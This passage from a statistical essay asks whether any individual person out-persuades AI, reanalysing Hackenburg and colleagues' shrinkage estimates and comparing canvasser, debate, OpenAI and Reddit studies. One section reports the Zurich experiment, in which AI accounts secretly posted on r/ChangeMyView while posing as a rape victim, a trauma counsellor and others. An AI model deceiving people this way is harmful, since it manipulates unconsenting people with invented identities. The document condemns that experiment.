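The model can't observe τ directly. It compares how much people's raw averages vary with how much they would vary through luck alone, and attributes the excess to true differences. When everyone has the same number of conversations, the calculation is roughly:

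τ² = variance of people's raw averages − σ²/n

For debaters with 18 conversations, luck alone should produce a variance of 400/18, or about 22.2. Suppose the variance of their raw averages is 20. The formula then gives −2.2, but a variance can't be negative, so the software reports zero, the nearest possible value. Statisticians call this a singular fit, and it means only that the debaters' results varied no more than you'd expect from luck alone.

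That can easily happen when people do differ. The variance of 56 raw averages is itself a noisy quantity, and true differences of a point or two add little to it. If σ is 20 and every debater has 18 conversations, the chance of estimating zero is about:

- 48% if the true τ is 0.7
- 22% if it is 2
- 5% if it is 3

The estimate of zero is therefore fairly good evidence against a spread of 3 points or more among debaters, weak evidence against a spread of 2 points, and almost no evidence against a spread of 0.7 points.

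Using zero would also have made the weight in the shrinkage formula zero, so every debater would have been given the class average no matter how they performed, even after a thousand conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used 0.7, the spread they estimated from all the classes together, and called this a "conservative fallback".

A τ of 0.7 is conservative compared with zero, because it leaves some room for exceptional debaters. It is less clearly conservative compared with the 2.1 implied for selected laypeople. About 95% of debaters would be within 1.4 points of their class average if τ were 0.7, but within about 4 points if it were 2.1, which would make it much more worthwhile to search for outstanding debaters.

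Debaters may really be more alike in persuasiveness than laypeople, since they have all had similar training and have all reached the late rounds of major competitions. But if success in debating has little to do with persuading strangers by text, choosing successful debaters wouldn't make the group any more alike at this task. The debaters' own data are too noisy to show which is true.

### Canvassers in British Columbia

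Other researchers have asked how much it matters who does the persuading. In *The Elements of Political Persuasion*, Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson studied canvassers in British Columbia before a 2009 referendum on replacing first-past-the-post elections with the single transferable vote, a more proportional system. They worked with the Yes campaign, whose canvassers were a varied group of activists aged 19 to 63.

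In an ordinary campaign, the best canvassers might choose the friendliest streets, or organisers might send them to the hardest ones. Dewan and colleagues prevented both by randomly assigning canvassers to voting areas around Vancouver.

They also randomised what each household heard. Some residents heard that the new system would be fairer, and others heard that it would give voters more choice and make politicians more accountable. Some got a flyer with an endorsement from a public figure, with or without one of these arguments. A comparison group heard only that there would be a referendum. Two to four days later, interviewers who didn't know what each household had heard asked residents how they planned to vote.

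The campaign increased the share of people intending to vote Yes by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 18 points.

Which canvasser came to the door seemed to matter much less. The canvasser's identity explained about 3% of the variation in Yes votes between areas, or 5% when Dewan and colleagues counted only households that heard one of the arguments. Neither figure was statistically significant. If all the canvassers had been equally persuasive, chance would have produced results at least this strong in about 23% and 15% of such experiments, respectively.

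They also checked whether canvassers differed more in their effect on voters with less education or political knowledge, who might be more open to a charismatic visitor. They found no sign of this either.

But the experiment was much smaller than planned because the campaign struggled to find enough canvassers. It visited 1,044 households instead of the 2,592 the researchers intended, and interviewers got an answer about voting from only 478 residents.

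Dewan and colleagues therefore used simulations to estimate how much canvassers could have differed without the study detecting it. They assumed that canvassers' effects on a resident's chance of voting Yes follow a bell curve. Results as weak as theirs were reasonably likely if the standard deviation of these effects was below about 20 percentage points, and very unlikely if it was above about 25.

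These are enormous differences. Suppose half of the canvassers are good, half are bad, and 42% of residents intend to vote Yes overall, as in the survey. With a standard deviation of 12.5 points, about 55% of the residents visited by good canvassers would intend to vote Yes, compared with about 30% of those visited by bad ones. That gap is more than twice the effect of the whole campaign, yet Dewan and colleagues found that even if canvassers differed this much, there would be about even odds of their experiment giving results this weak.

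Converting the spread between canvassers to standard deviations allows a rough comparison with the AI experiments. When 42% of people answer Yes, individual answers have a standard deviation of about 49 percentage points, so a spread of 20 points between canvassers is about 0.4 standard deviations. With σ assumed to be 20 points, that corresponds to a spread of 8 points. An experiment that can rule out only spreads larger than about 8 points cannot distinguish a τ of 0.7 from one of 2.1.

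The canvassers also followed scripts, so the experiment mostly compared how well people delivered the same arguments. Dewan and colleagues acknowledge that the best persuaders may be those who choose the right thing to say at the right time, which a script prevents. The debaters and laypeople who competed with AI could choose their own arguments. If persuasive skill depends mostly on that choice, their persuasiveness should have varied more from person to person than the canvassers' did.

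### Discussion leaders in São Tomé

An earlier experiment seemed to show that individuals matter a great deal. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where citizens discussed policy in groups with randomly assigned leaders. Dewan and colleagues, including Humphreys, report that a leader's characteristics often predicted up to 50% of the variation in what groups concluded.

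Dewan and colleagues reanalysed nine yes-or-no questions from that study and estimated an average standard deviation between leaders of 34 percentage points, well above what their own data allow for canvassers. The exact figure is doubtful because they also report that seven of the nine standard deviations were above 50 points, which would make the average at least 39.

Even if the true figure is somewhat different, it is not a good guide to τ. The leaders had different political preferences and could make different arguments, so a group's conclusions may have depended on which side its leader took. Two equally persuasive leaders who argued for opposite policies would lead their groups to very different conclusions. In the AI experiments, by contrast, everyone argued for the same side of each issue.

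A person leading a meeting also has more ways to influence the result than a person in a text chat. The leader can decide who speaks and when to move on, and can summarize the group's view in a way that favors their own. Members who privately disagree may go along with the summary.

Leaders don't always have such an influence. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues had a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters discuss how the country should use its income from natural gas. The discussions changed some of the participants' views, but the researchers found no evidence that the small-group leaders had affected the results. This may be because the leaders were running the discussions rather than trying to win them.

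Evidence from ordinary people is closer to the task in the AI experiments. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes a study in which more than 400 Americans wrote arguments about immigration, climate and transgender rights for readers who disagreed with them. There were more than 3,000 readers, and about 30% of the attempts at persuasion succeeded. Writers did better if they could see the issue from the reader's point of view, and worse if they emphasised their own political knowledge.

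If such traits predict success, some people must be more persuasive than others. But a trait can predict success reliably and still make only a small difference, and the reported results don't include how much persuasiveness varied between writers. The results are also about single written messages, where a writer can't find out what the reader thinks and respond to it.

### What the tournament suggests about skill

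The best available check on τ may be the tournament that Hackenburg and colleagues held before Study 1, which selected the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. If ordinary people differ a lot in persuasive skill, the selected group should be much better than average. If they differ very little, those selected were mostly lucky and would do about as well as anyone else in new conversations.

Selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than random laypeople in Study 1. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the tournament had identified the best people perfectly, a 2.5-point gain would mean that the standard deviation of persuasiveness across people (τ) was only about 1.4 points.

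The tournament was far from perfect, because those who reached the end had held only about 13 conversations each. Luck reduces the gain from selection:

expected gain = 1.75 × τ × √weight

The weight comes from the shrinkage formula. With σ at 20 and n at 13, a τ of 0.7 would produce a gain of 0.2 points, a τ of 2.1 would produce 1.3 points, and a τ of about 3 would produce the full 2.5. These figures are based on a single ranking, but the tournament had four rounds and many entrants left after only a few conversations. The real selection was probably less accurate, so the true τ would have to be a little larger to produce the same gain.

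However, selected laypeople also had better pay and more preparation than random ones. If these advantages accounted for half of the 2.5 points, τ would be about 2. If they accounted for nearly all of the 2.5 points, the tournament results would be consistent with people being almost equally persuasive.

The 2.5-point gain is also uncertain. With σ at 20, its 95% confidence interval runs from a little under 1 point to a little over 4. A gain at the lower end would be consistent with a τ well under 2, even if selection had produced all of it.

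A spread of about 2 points therefore seems a reasonable guess for ordinary people. It fits the tournament results if selection and better conditions mattered about equally, and it is close to the 2.1 implied for selected laypeople. A spread of 0.7 would mean that pay, practice and chance, rather than selection, produced nearly the whole gain. That is possible, but a few hours of practice, without feedback on how much they had changed anyone's mind, don't seem likely to make people so much more persuasive.

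Which of these values is right matters a great deal to anyone looking for exceptional persuaders. If τ is 2, about 1 person in 44 is at least 4 points more persuasive than their class average, and a recruiter could find several by testing a few hundred people for long enough. If τ is 0.7, fewer than 1 person in 100 million is that persuasive.

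## Looking for a person who beats the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody who clearly beat the AI among the 275 laypeople and debaters in Studies 1 and 2. They had 318 individual estimates, because 43 debaters took part both before and after coaching. They checked whether anyone's shrunken estimate exceeded the AI's effect of 13.9 points in these studies, how likely a new person would be to exceed it, and how many unshrunken estimates were significantly above it. Adding the canvassers from Study 3 did not change their conclusions.

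The three checks agree, but all of them could easily have missed a person who was a few points better than the AI. The illustrative calculations below show why. As before, they take σ (the scatter in persuadees' scores) to be 20 points, and they assume that everyone in a class had the same number of conversations and that the AI's effect is known exactly.

### The highest estimate

The highest of the 318 shrunken estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which is 4.0 points below the AI. This gap is not decisive, because the estimate includes only 0.2 points for that debater's extra skill above the coached debaters' average of 9.7.

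For a coached debater with 25 conversations, a shrunken estimate keeps only about 3% of the raw lead if the spread between persuaders (τ) is 0.7. The top debater's raw lead would then have been:

0.2 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 7 points

That would put their raw average at about 16 or 17, above the AI's. The figure is very rough because 0.2 is a difference between two rounded numbers. It also does not mean that the debater beat the AI, because if all 43 coached debaters were equally persuasive, the luckiest would typically have a raw average of about 18.5.

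The same arithmetic gives the score that a coached debater would have needed for a shrunken estimate of 13.9. The model would have had to credit them with a lead of 4.2 points:

4.2 ÷ 0.03 = 140 points

With a τ of 0.7, passing this test would have required moving people by 140 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so no coached debater could have passed, however good they were. If the model had used a τ of about 2, which seems plausible for ordinary people, a debater could have passed but would have needed a raw average of around 30, more than twice the AI's effect.

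So the fact that all the shrunken estimates were below 13.9 is not very informative. This was almost inevitable, because the class averages were well below the AI's and the estimated spread was small.

### The chance that a new person would beat it

Hackenburg and colleagues also calculated how likely a new member of each class would be to beat the AI. They assumed that true effects within a class follow a bell curve, so the answer depends on how many standard deviations separate the class average from the AI:

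distance = (13.9 − class average) ÷ τ

Selected laypeople had the highest figure of any class, at 0.09%, or roughly 1 person in 1,100. The AI is about 3.1 standard deviations above their average, given their implied τ of about 2.15 before rounding.

For elite debaters, with the fallback τ of 0.7, the AI is 8 standard deviations away and the chance of beating it is less than 1 in a quadrillion. These estimates imply that an online worker who did well in a tournament is vastly more likely to beat the AI than a champion debater is, even though the debaters were more persuasive on average. That is hard to believe, and it results only from the two classes having different values of τ, which the data can barely determine.

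The table shows how much the chance depends on it.

| True spread (τ) | Selected layperson | Elite debater | Coached debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | practically none | practically none | 1 in a billion |
| 1.4 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 |
| 2.15 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 39 |
| 3 | 1 in 78 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 12 |

The coached debaters came closest to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues put a coached debater's chance of beating it below 0.1% too, so their estimate of τ for this group must have been under about 1.4. But if the true value were 2.15, a study with 43 debaters would still produce an estimate that low nearly three times in ten. One coached debater in 39 would then be more persuasive than the AI, and the 43 who took part would probably include at least one.

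The bell curve is a further assumption, and it matters most at the extremes, where there are no data. Suppose that 1 person in 200 has a gift for persuasion worth 10 points, and that everyone else in their class is equally persuasive. The standard deviation of true effects is then:

10 × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 0.7

With the same spread, a bell curve would make an outlier practically impossible, but here 1 person in 200 beats the AI. This holds even among random laypeople, whose gifted members would reach 14.7. A study of 275 people would have about a one in four chance of including nobody with the gift.

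Such a sharp division between the gifted and the rest is unlikely, but a milder departure from the bell curve also matters. Statisticians often use Student's t distribution when they expect more extreme values. With five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the chance for a selected layperson rises from 0.09% to 0.5%.

Exceptionally persuasive people could also be rarer than they would be on a bell curve. People can type only so fast, and even coached debaters matched only the constrained AI. If persuading someone by text depends largely on how much you can write in 14 minutes, there may be a limit that no amount of talent can overcome. Researchers would need far more data on individuals to know which is closer to the truth.

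### What a missing outlier implies

Even a tiny chance per person adds up when there are many people. If each has the same chance p of beating the AI, then among N people:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.09%, there is about an 8% chance that the 87 selected laypeople who took part included at least one outlier. You would therefore expect to find none among them whether or not such people exist. With 1,000 selected laypeople, the chance would rise to 59%, but selecting that many would take a tournament with about 13,000 entrants.

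These figures are as sensitive to τ as the individual chances are. If τ were 1.5, the chance of an outlier among 1,000 selected laypeople would be only 0.4%. If τ were 3, the chance would be 67% among just 87, and 1,000 would almost certainly include several outliers.

If all of the UK's roughly 55 million adults entered the tournament, about 5.5 million would be selected. If 0.09% of those were more persuasive than the AI, that would be about 5,000 people. This estimate is unreliable because it extends a bell curve far beyond the data. Still, the 0.09% figure isn't evidence that no human can match the AI, since it implies that thousands can.

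### Three scores above the AI

Unshrunken estimates avoid the problem with the highest estimate, but they include all of each person's luck. Even if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the average for their class, about 36 of the 318 unshrunken estimates would exceed 13.9.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore counted only the estimates that were significantly above the AI's (one-sided p < .05). A person exactly as persuasive as the AI would score that high less than 5% of the time. Three estimates qualified, and the smallest p-value was .010. Chance alone would produce about 16 (5% of 318), so the researchers concluded that there was no sign of anyone better than the AI.

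But 16 is the expected number only if all the persuaders are as persuasive as the AI, and the class averages had already shown that they are not. Getting 3 instead of 16 mostly confirms this. A better test of whether the three people were just lucky is to compare 3 with the number of high scores you'd expect if everyone were only as persuasive as their class average.

Take an elite debater with a true effect of 8.3 points and 18 conversations. The chance error in their average is about 4.7 points, so to be significantly above the AI they need a score of about:

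13.9 + 1.645 × 4.7 ≈ 21.6

They would have to be lucky by 13.3 points, about 2.8 times the chance error, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for each class, using the exact average number of conversations.

| Class | Estimates | Score needed | Chance for a person at the class average | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 25.3 | 0.15% | 0.19 |
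| Selected laypeople | 87 | 23.6 | 0.27% | 0.24 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21.6 | 0.22% | 0.12 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 20.5 | 0.35% | 0.15 |
| All | 318 | | | 0.70 |

We would expect about one high score by luck, and there were three. If luck alone produces 0.7 on average, three or more would occur in only about 1 study in 30. This weakly suggests that some people really are well above their class average.

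It is only a hint, because the expected number depends on guesses. If σ is 25 instead of 20, the expected number rises to about 1.5, and it also rises if some people had far fewer conversations than others. If τ is 2.15 in every class, it is about 1.3, and three or more high scores would be unremarkable. No single result is convincing by itself either, because with 318 estimates its p-value would have to be below about .00016, and the smallest was .010.

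The larger problem is that a person who really was better than the AI would probably not have been among the three. Suppose a debater has a true effect of 16.9, which is 3 points above the AI's. They would still need to score about 21.6 after 18 conversations, which is about one standard error above their true effect. They would do that about 16% of the time, so the test would miss them about 84% of the time.

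The next table gives the chance of a significant result for people with different true leads over the AI.

| Conversations | 3 points better | 6 points better | 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (random laypeople) | 11% | 21% | 41% |
| 18 (elite debaters) | 16% | 36% | 68% |
| 25 (coached debaters) | 19% | 44% | 80% |
| 100 | 44% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 83% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

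The study was therefore reasonably good at detecting a debater who was 10 points better than the AI, but such a debater's true effect would be nearly three times the class average. It was poor at detecting anyone with a smaller, more plausible lead. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to compare classes, so this is not really a criticism of their design.

### A study that could find one

The best way to find an outlier would be to retest the top scorers in many new conversations and judge them only by those results.

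Researchers could retest the top 10 of the 56 elite debaters, giving each 300 new conversations. A debater who was truly 3 points better than the AI would have about an 82% chance of making the top 10 on the original 18 conversations and, if retested, an 83% chance of scoring significantly above the AI. The two stages together would find such a debater about two-thirds of the time, compared with 16% for the original test. An ordinary debater would almost never pass, because luck rarely raises an average over 300 conversations by more than 2 or 3 points.

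This would take 3,000 conversations, or about 70 hours for each of the ten debaters. At £30 an hour, their wages would come to about £21,000. Seventy hours is a lot to ask of each debater, but Hackenburg and colleagues ran nearly 19,000 conversations in all, so a team like theirs could easily manage 3,000.

The existing data include a small retest, because 43 debaters returned for Study 2. If skill varies between debaters, those who did well before coaching should tend to do well after it. But each debater had so few conversations that the expected correlation between their two scores is only about 0.2 if τ is 2.15, and about 0.03 if it is 0.7. With 43 people, chance would typically move the correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. Even with the best analysis of these data, it would therefore be hard to tell a class with several outstanding persuaders from a class with none.

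### Ranking an AI among debaters

Several other researchers have ranked an AI among individual people, and in some of these rankings people place above the AI. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing which side was the AI. They chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities, such as clarity and use of evidence.

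Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters by average score. The five people who ranked above it appear to be the kind of people the larger study looked for and did not find.

Five of the 20 people scored higher than Llama, but that could be due to luck. Llama's score came from 100 debates and each person's from only about five, so luck affected the human scores much more. If all 20 people had been equally good and slightly worse than Llama (by two-thirds of the chance error in one person's score), about five would still have finished above it. Some of the five may have been better than Llama, but they would have had to debate it again to show that.

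The scores also measure how well someone debated, which is different from how much they persuaded the audience. Llama was strongest on presentation, usually scoring higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Belluzzo and colleagues did ask raters for their own views before and after, and found that they tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner. The winning side may have persuaded them, or raters who were warming to one side for other reasons may also have thought it argued better.

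Earlier, *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) tested Agent4Debate, a team of AI agents that prepare and argue a case together. Ten human debaters and several versions of the system debated in random pairings and received chess-style Elo ratings, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Human judges produced one set of ratings and an automated judge another. In both, versions using the strongest models did about as well as the people or better. But only 30 of the debates were between Agent4Debate and a person, about three per human debater, which is too few to reveal much about any one person.

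### What a percentile means

OpenAI has used a different kind of ranking to decide how risky its models are. Its *o3-mini system card* (2025) describes a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive replies that people had written to them, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, producing 3,000 ratings. The evaluators were judging arguments about someone else's opinion, so a reply could score well without changing anyone's mind.

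GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI defines the percentile as the chance that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply. It offers roughly the interpretation that the models are more persuasive than 80 to 90% of people, but comparing replies can give a very different result from comparing people.

Even excellent writers produce some weak replies. In an invented example, ratings of AI replies and of human replies both have a standard deviation of 1 unit. An AI reply will beat a human reply 78% of the time if the AI's average is about 1.1 units higher. Now suppose that most of the variation is between replies by the same person, and that people's own averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5 units. The AI is then:

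1.1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.2 standard deviations

above the average writer, which puts it ahead of nearly 99% of writers. The same AI is at the 78th percentile by one definition and almost the 99th by the other.

The OpenAI o3-mini System Card concludes that the model "does not outperform top human writers". That may have been true at the time, but the percentile can't show it. To compare the model with top writers, OpenAI would have had to identify them and average each one's replies.

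### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich ranked an AI among individual people on r/ChangeMyView by experimenting on the forum's users without their knowledge. According to their preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The team discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

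For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. Some replies were based only on the post. For personalised replies, an AI first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past writing. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The researchers compared the success rate of each type of reply with those of individual users who had made at least 30 comments in the previous year. They defined "experts" as users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

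| Type of AI reply | Share that earned a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the post only | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Trained on past winners | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |

The average for human comments was 2.7%. By this measure the AI beat almost everyone, though about 2% of the experts had a higher success rate than even the personalised replies.

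It is unclear whether those experts were better persuaders than the AI. Users choose which posts to answer and can pick posters who already sound doubtful, while the AI had to answer whatever posts passed the researchers' filter. A high rate over as few as 30 comments could also be luck. The AI had an advantage too, since each of its replies was the best of 16 drafts. Deltas are also public and easy to give, so they may reflect a good argument more than a changed mind.

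The results suggest that people differ in how well they persuade. Experts had earned their status before the year in which the researchers measured everyone's success, and about 25% of them beat the 9% rate that year, compared with about 11% of all users. Past success therefore predicted later success, although this comparison can't separate skill at arguing from skill at choosing whom to argue with.

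The experiment had serious ethical failings. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's users had not consented and that its rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They admitted breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

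The forum's moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that an ethics committee had made non-binding recommendations for changes beforehand. The researchers later decided not to publish.

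The deception also affects the numbers. If a reply succeeds because the poster believes it comes from a rape survivor, its delta partly measures how well lying works. Honest users can't invent a relevant life story for each post, so the percentiles compare an AI that could lie with people who presumably mostly did not.

Linch accepts that the study was unethical and unfair but thinks this makes it more realistic, because anyone using AI to manipulate people will also cheat. That is a reasonable point about the danger of AI manipulation, but it doesn't help much with finding out whether people can match AI when both argue honestly.

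Linch also contrasts the study's 98th percentile with the 78th that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o in an earlier test, and takes the difference as a sign that typical experiments understate what AI can do. But the two percentiles are defined differently, and as the invented example shows, the same AI could score both. The tests also used different models. Linch attributes the 98th-percentile result to GPT-4o, but the replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

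### The persuaders nobody tested

The strongest human persuaders may never have taken part. Besides Bill Clinton, Linch's examples of peak human ability include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, Donald Trump on television and in tweets, and the best comedians. Tadepalli called the AI's opponents the "best humans we can find", but they were only the best a research team could recruit for £30 to £140 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians "may fare better".

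The evidence about even the most accomplished participants is thin. Suppose that researchers had measured all four world champions perfectly and found every one of them less persuasive than the AI. The true share of world champions who can beat the AI could still be as high as 53%, because at that share there would be a 5% chance of picking four who can't:

(1 − 0.53)^4 ≈ 0.05

For all 56 elite debaters, the equivalent limit is about 5%. Both limits would be higher with the researchers' actual measurements, which were noisy.

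As the objection says, nobody has tested the most persuasive people, but that doesn't show that Kissinger would have beaten the AI in this experiment. He would have been trying to persuade a stranger on a survey website who didn't know who he was. He would have had 14 minutes to type his case on a topic such as the state pension age. Much of a statesman's persuasiveness comes from the power to make promises and threats, which he wouldn't have in an anonymous text chat. Trump's tweets, by contrast, reach people who already have strong feelings about him.

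It is also possible to estimate how good the best person in a very large population would be at this particular task. Random laypeople averaged 4.7 points. If their effects follow a bell curve with a τ of 2.15, the best person in a million would be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average:

4.7 + 4.75 × 2.15 ≈ 14.9

That is only 1 point better than the AI, even after a perfect search through a million people. With a τ of 3, the same person would reach about 19, and with a τ of 0.7, only about 8. Training could raise these figures, but the debaters' years of practice don't seem to have added much.

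Fame is a poor guide to who might beat the AI. The experts on r/ChangeMyView look like better candidates than politicians, since they already spend their free time persuading strangers in writing. Researchers could also choose among them by their record of deltas, which users award to people who change their view. Hackenburg and colleagues did not recruit from the forum. Inviting its few dozen most successful users, then retesting the best of them over several hundred conversations each, would test the AI much harder than recruiting another group of debaters.

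## Comparing results by issue and by audience

A person who is less persuasive than the AI overall might still match it on one issue, such as immigration, or with one audience, such as pensioners, and a campaign could use them there. To look for such cases, Hackenburg and colleagues split the results of Studies 1 and 2 by policy issue and by type of persuadee. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 audience groups. Its lead was much smaller with persuadees who already leaned towards the policy, but their support also had the least room to increase.

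All these comparisons are with the average human persuader, so they don't rule out that some individual beats the AI on one issue or with one audience.

### The ten issues

AI's advantage ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across issues. The article gives only this range and leaves the figures for each issue to an appendix, so it doesn't show whether people came closest to matching AI on, say, the monarchy or the state pension age.

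Some of the range must be luck. Studies 1 and 2 had about 4,200 conversations with human persuaders and 6,500 with the unconstrained AI, or roughly 420 and 650 per issue. If σ (the scatter in persuadees' scores) is again 20 points, the chance error in AI's advantage on one issue is:

20 × √(1/420 + 1/650) ≈ 1.25 points

The AI's lead over all the human persuaders together was roughly 6 points. If its true lead were 6 points on every issue, ten estimates with this much error would typically span about 4 points. They spanned 6.6, so the lead probably does differ by issue. But the smallest of ten estimates is usually too small. Shrinking the estimated 3.0-point lead on the closest issue towards the average, as with the estimates for individuals, gives a lead of about 4 points.

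An AI's persuasiveness also depends on the topic. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) describes debates between people and an AI presented as either American or Chinese. People's stated positions moved towards the AI's more slowly on political topics than on non-political ones. Human persuaders might have found politics harder too, so this doesn't show that they come closer to matching AI on political topics.

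### Four groups without a clear lead

Hackenburg and colleagues chose 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics in advance and used them to divide the people being persuaded into 49 groups. AI's advantage was significant in 45 of these and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The article doesn't name the other four groups or make clear whether the range includes them.

The AI may still have been ahead of people in those four. A result is non-significant whenever its 95% interval includes zero, and a wide interval can include zero even when the AI is far ahead. Suppose the AI leads by 6 points among people with doctorates, with an interval from 1 point behind to 13 ahead, and by 2 points among homeowners, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 ahead. Only the lead among homeowners is significant, although the estimated lead is smaller there.

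The table shows how much group size matters if the AI's true lead is 6 points in every group and σ is 20. The actual intervals would be a little wider, because the researchers' model also allows for differences between persuaders.

| Group's share of persuadees | Conversations with people | Typical 95% interval | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,100 | 4.9 to 7.1 | nearly 100% |
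| 10% | 420 | 3.5 to 8.5 | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 210 | 2.5 to 9.5 | 92% |
| 2% | 84 | 0.5 to 11.5 | 57% |
| 1% | 42 | −1.8 to 13.8 | 33% |

The 14 characteristics divide persuadees into 49 groups. Each persuadee belongs to one group per characteristic, so the average group contains 14/49, or about 29%, of them. A comparison within a group that large would almost always detect a 6-point lead. Each of the four groups where no lead was detected is therefore probably either very small or one where the AI's lead was smaller. Only a smaller lead would suggest a more favourable audience for human persuaders.

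To show that people matched the AI, a study would need a narrow interval around zero for the difference between their effects. The researchers found one when they slowed the AI down, with its effect within 2 points of the coached debaters' in either direction.

The 45 significant results also overlap, which makes them weaker evidence than 45 independent results would be. A retired woman with a degree counts among women, older people and graduates, and the same conversations appear 14 times across the 49 groups. Everyone in these groups had chosen to take part in online research.

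### Testing whether groups differ

A significant lead in one group and a non-significant lead in another do not show that the groups differ. Suppose the AI leads by 5 points among men and 3 points among women, and each figure has a chance error of 2 points. Dividing each lead by its error gives 2.5 for men and 1.5 for women. The usual cut-off is 1.96, so only the lead among men is significant.

The difference between the two leads is 2 points, and it has a chance error of its own:

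√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

Dividing 2 by 2.8 gives 0.7, far below 1.96, so there is no good evidence here that men and women differ. Statisticians call this an interaction test, and they call a characteristic that changes the size of AI's advantage a moderator.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when Americans had been led to believe it was biased against their party. The reduction was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference was far from statistically significant (interaction test, p = 0.40).

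Testing many characteristics creates a further problem. If none of 14 characteristics made any difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore corrected their 14 interaction tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

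A researcher using the procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own cut-off:

cut-off = 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

They then look for the largest p-value at or below its cut-off. That result and every result with a smaller p-value count as significant. This invented example has five tests.

| Characteristic | p-value | Rank | Cut-off | q-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
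| Age | 0.004 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Income | 0.022 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.047 | Yes |
| Education | 0.028 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.047 | Yes |
| Gender | 0.045 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.056 | No |
| Region | 0.300 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.300 | No |

Income misses its own cut-off but still counts as significant, because education has a larger p-value and meets its cut-off. Gender would have been significant if the study had tested nothing else. A result's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which it would still count as significant, so a researcher who sets the limit at 5% keeps every result with a q-value of 0.05 or less.

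With 14 tests, the cut-offs for the two smallest p-values are about 0.004 and 0.007. Two characteristics, the persuadee's attitude before the conversation and their knowledge of the issue, passed easily with p-values below 0.001.

The other 12 characteristics may still matter a little. If a characteristic split persuadees into equal halves and the AI's lead were 2 points larger in one half, the study would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference after the correction, assuming σ is 20.

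### People who already agree

Prior attitude made the larger difference. AI's advantage was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th.

People may be relatively good at persuading those who are already sympathetic, but the AI's lead would shrink with this audience anyway because of a ceiling effect, since the scale stops at 100. If a persuadee starts at 90, an AI that would otherwise have moved them 14 points can move them only 10, while a person who would have moved them 8 points still does. The AI's lead falls from 6 points to 2, even though neither has argued any differently.

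The effect can also be more gradual. Suppose AI and people each close a fixed share of the distance from the starting score to 100, and AI's share is larger. AI's advantage is then proportional to that distance. For the advantage to fall from 8.7 to 3.7, the distance has to shrink by a factor of about 2.35, which is roughly what happens when the starting score rises from 30 to 70.

If the 25th and 75th percentiles were near those scores, having less room for change could explain the whole difference. If the percentiles were closer together, say at 35 and 60, less room would explain a fall to only about 5.4 points, and people would really be doing somewhat better with sympathetic audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that less room for change may be part of the explanation.

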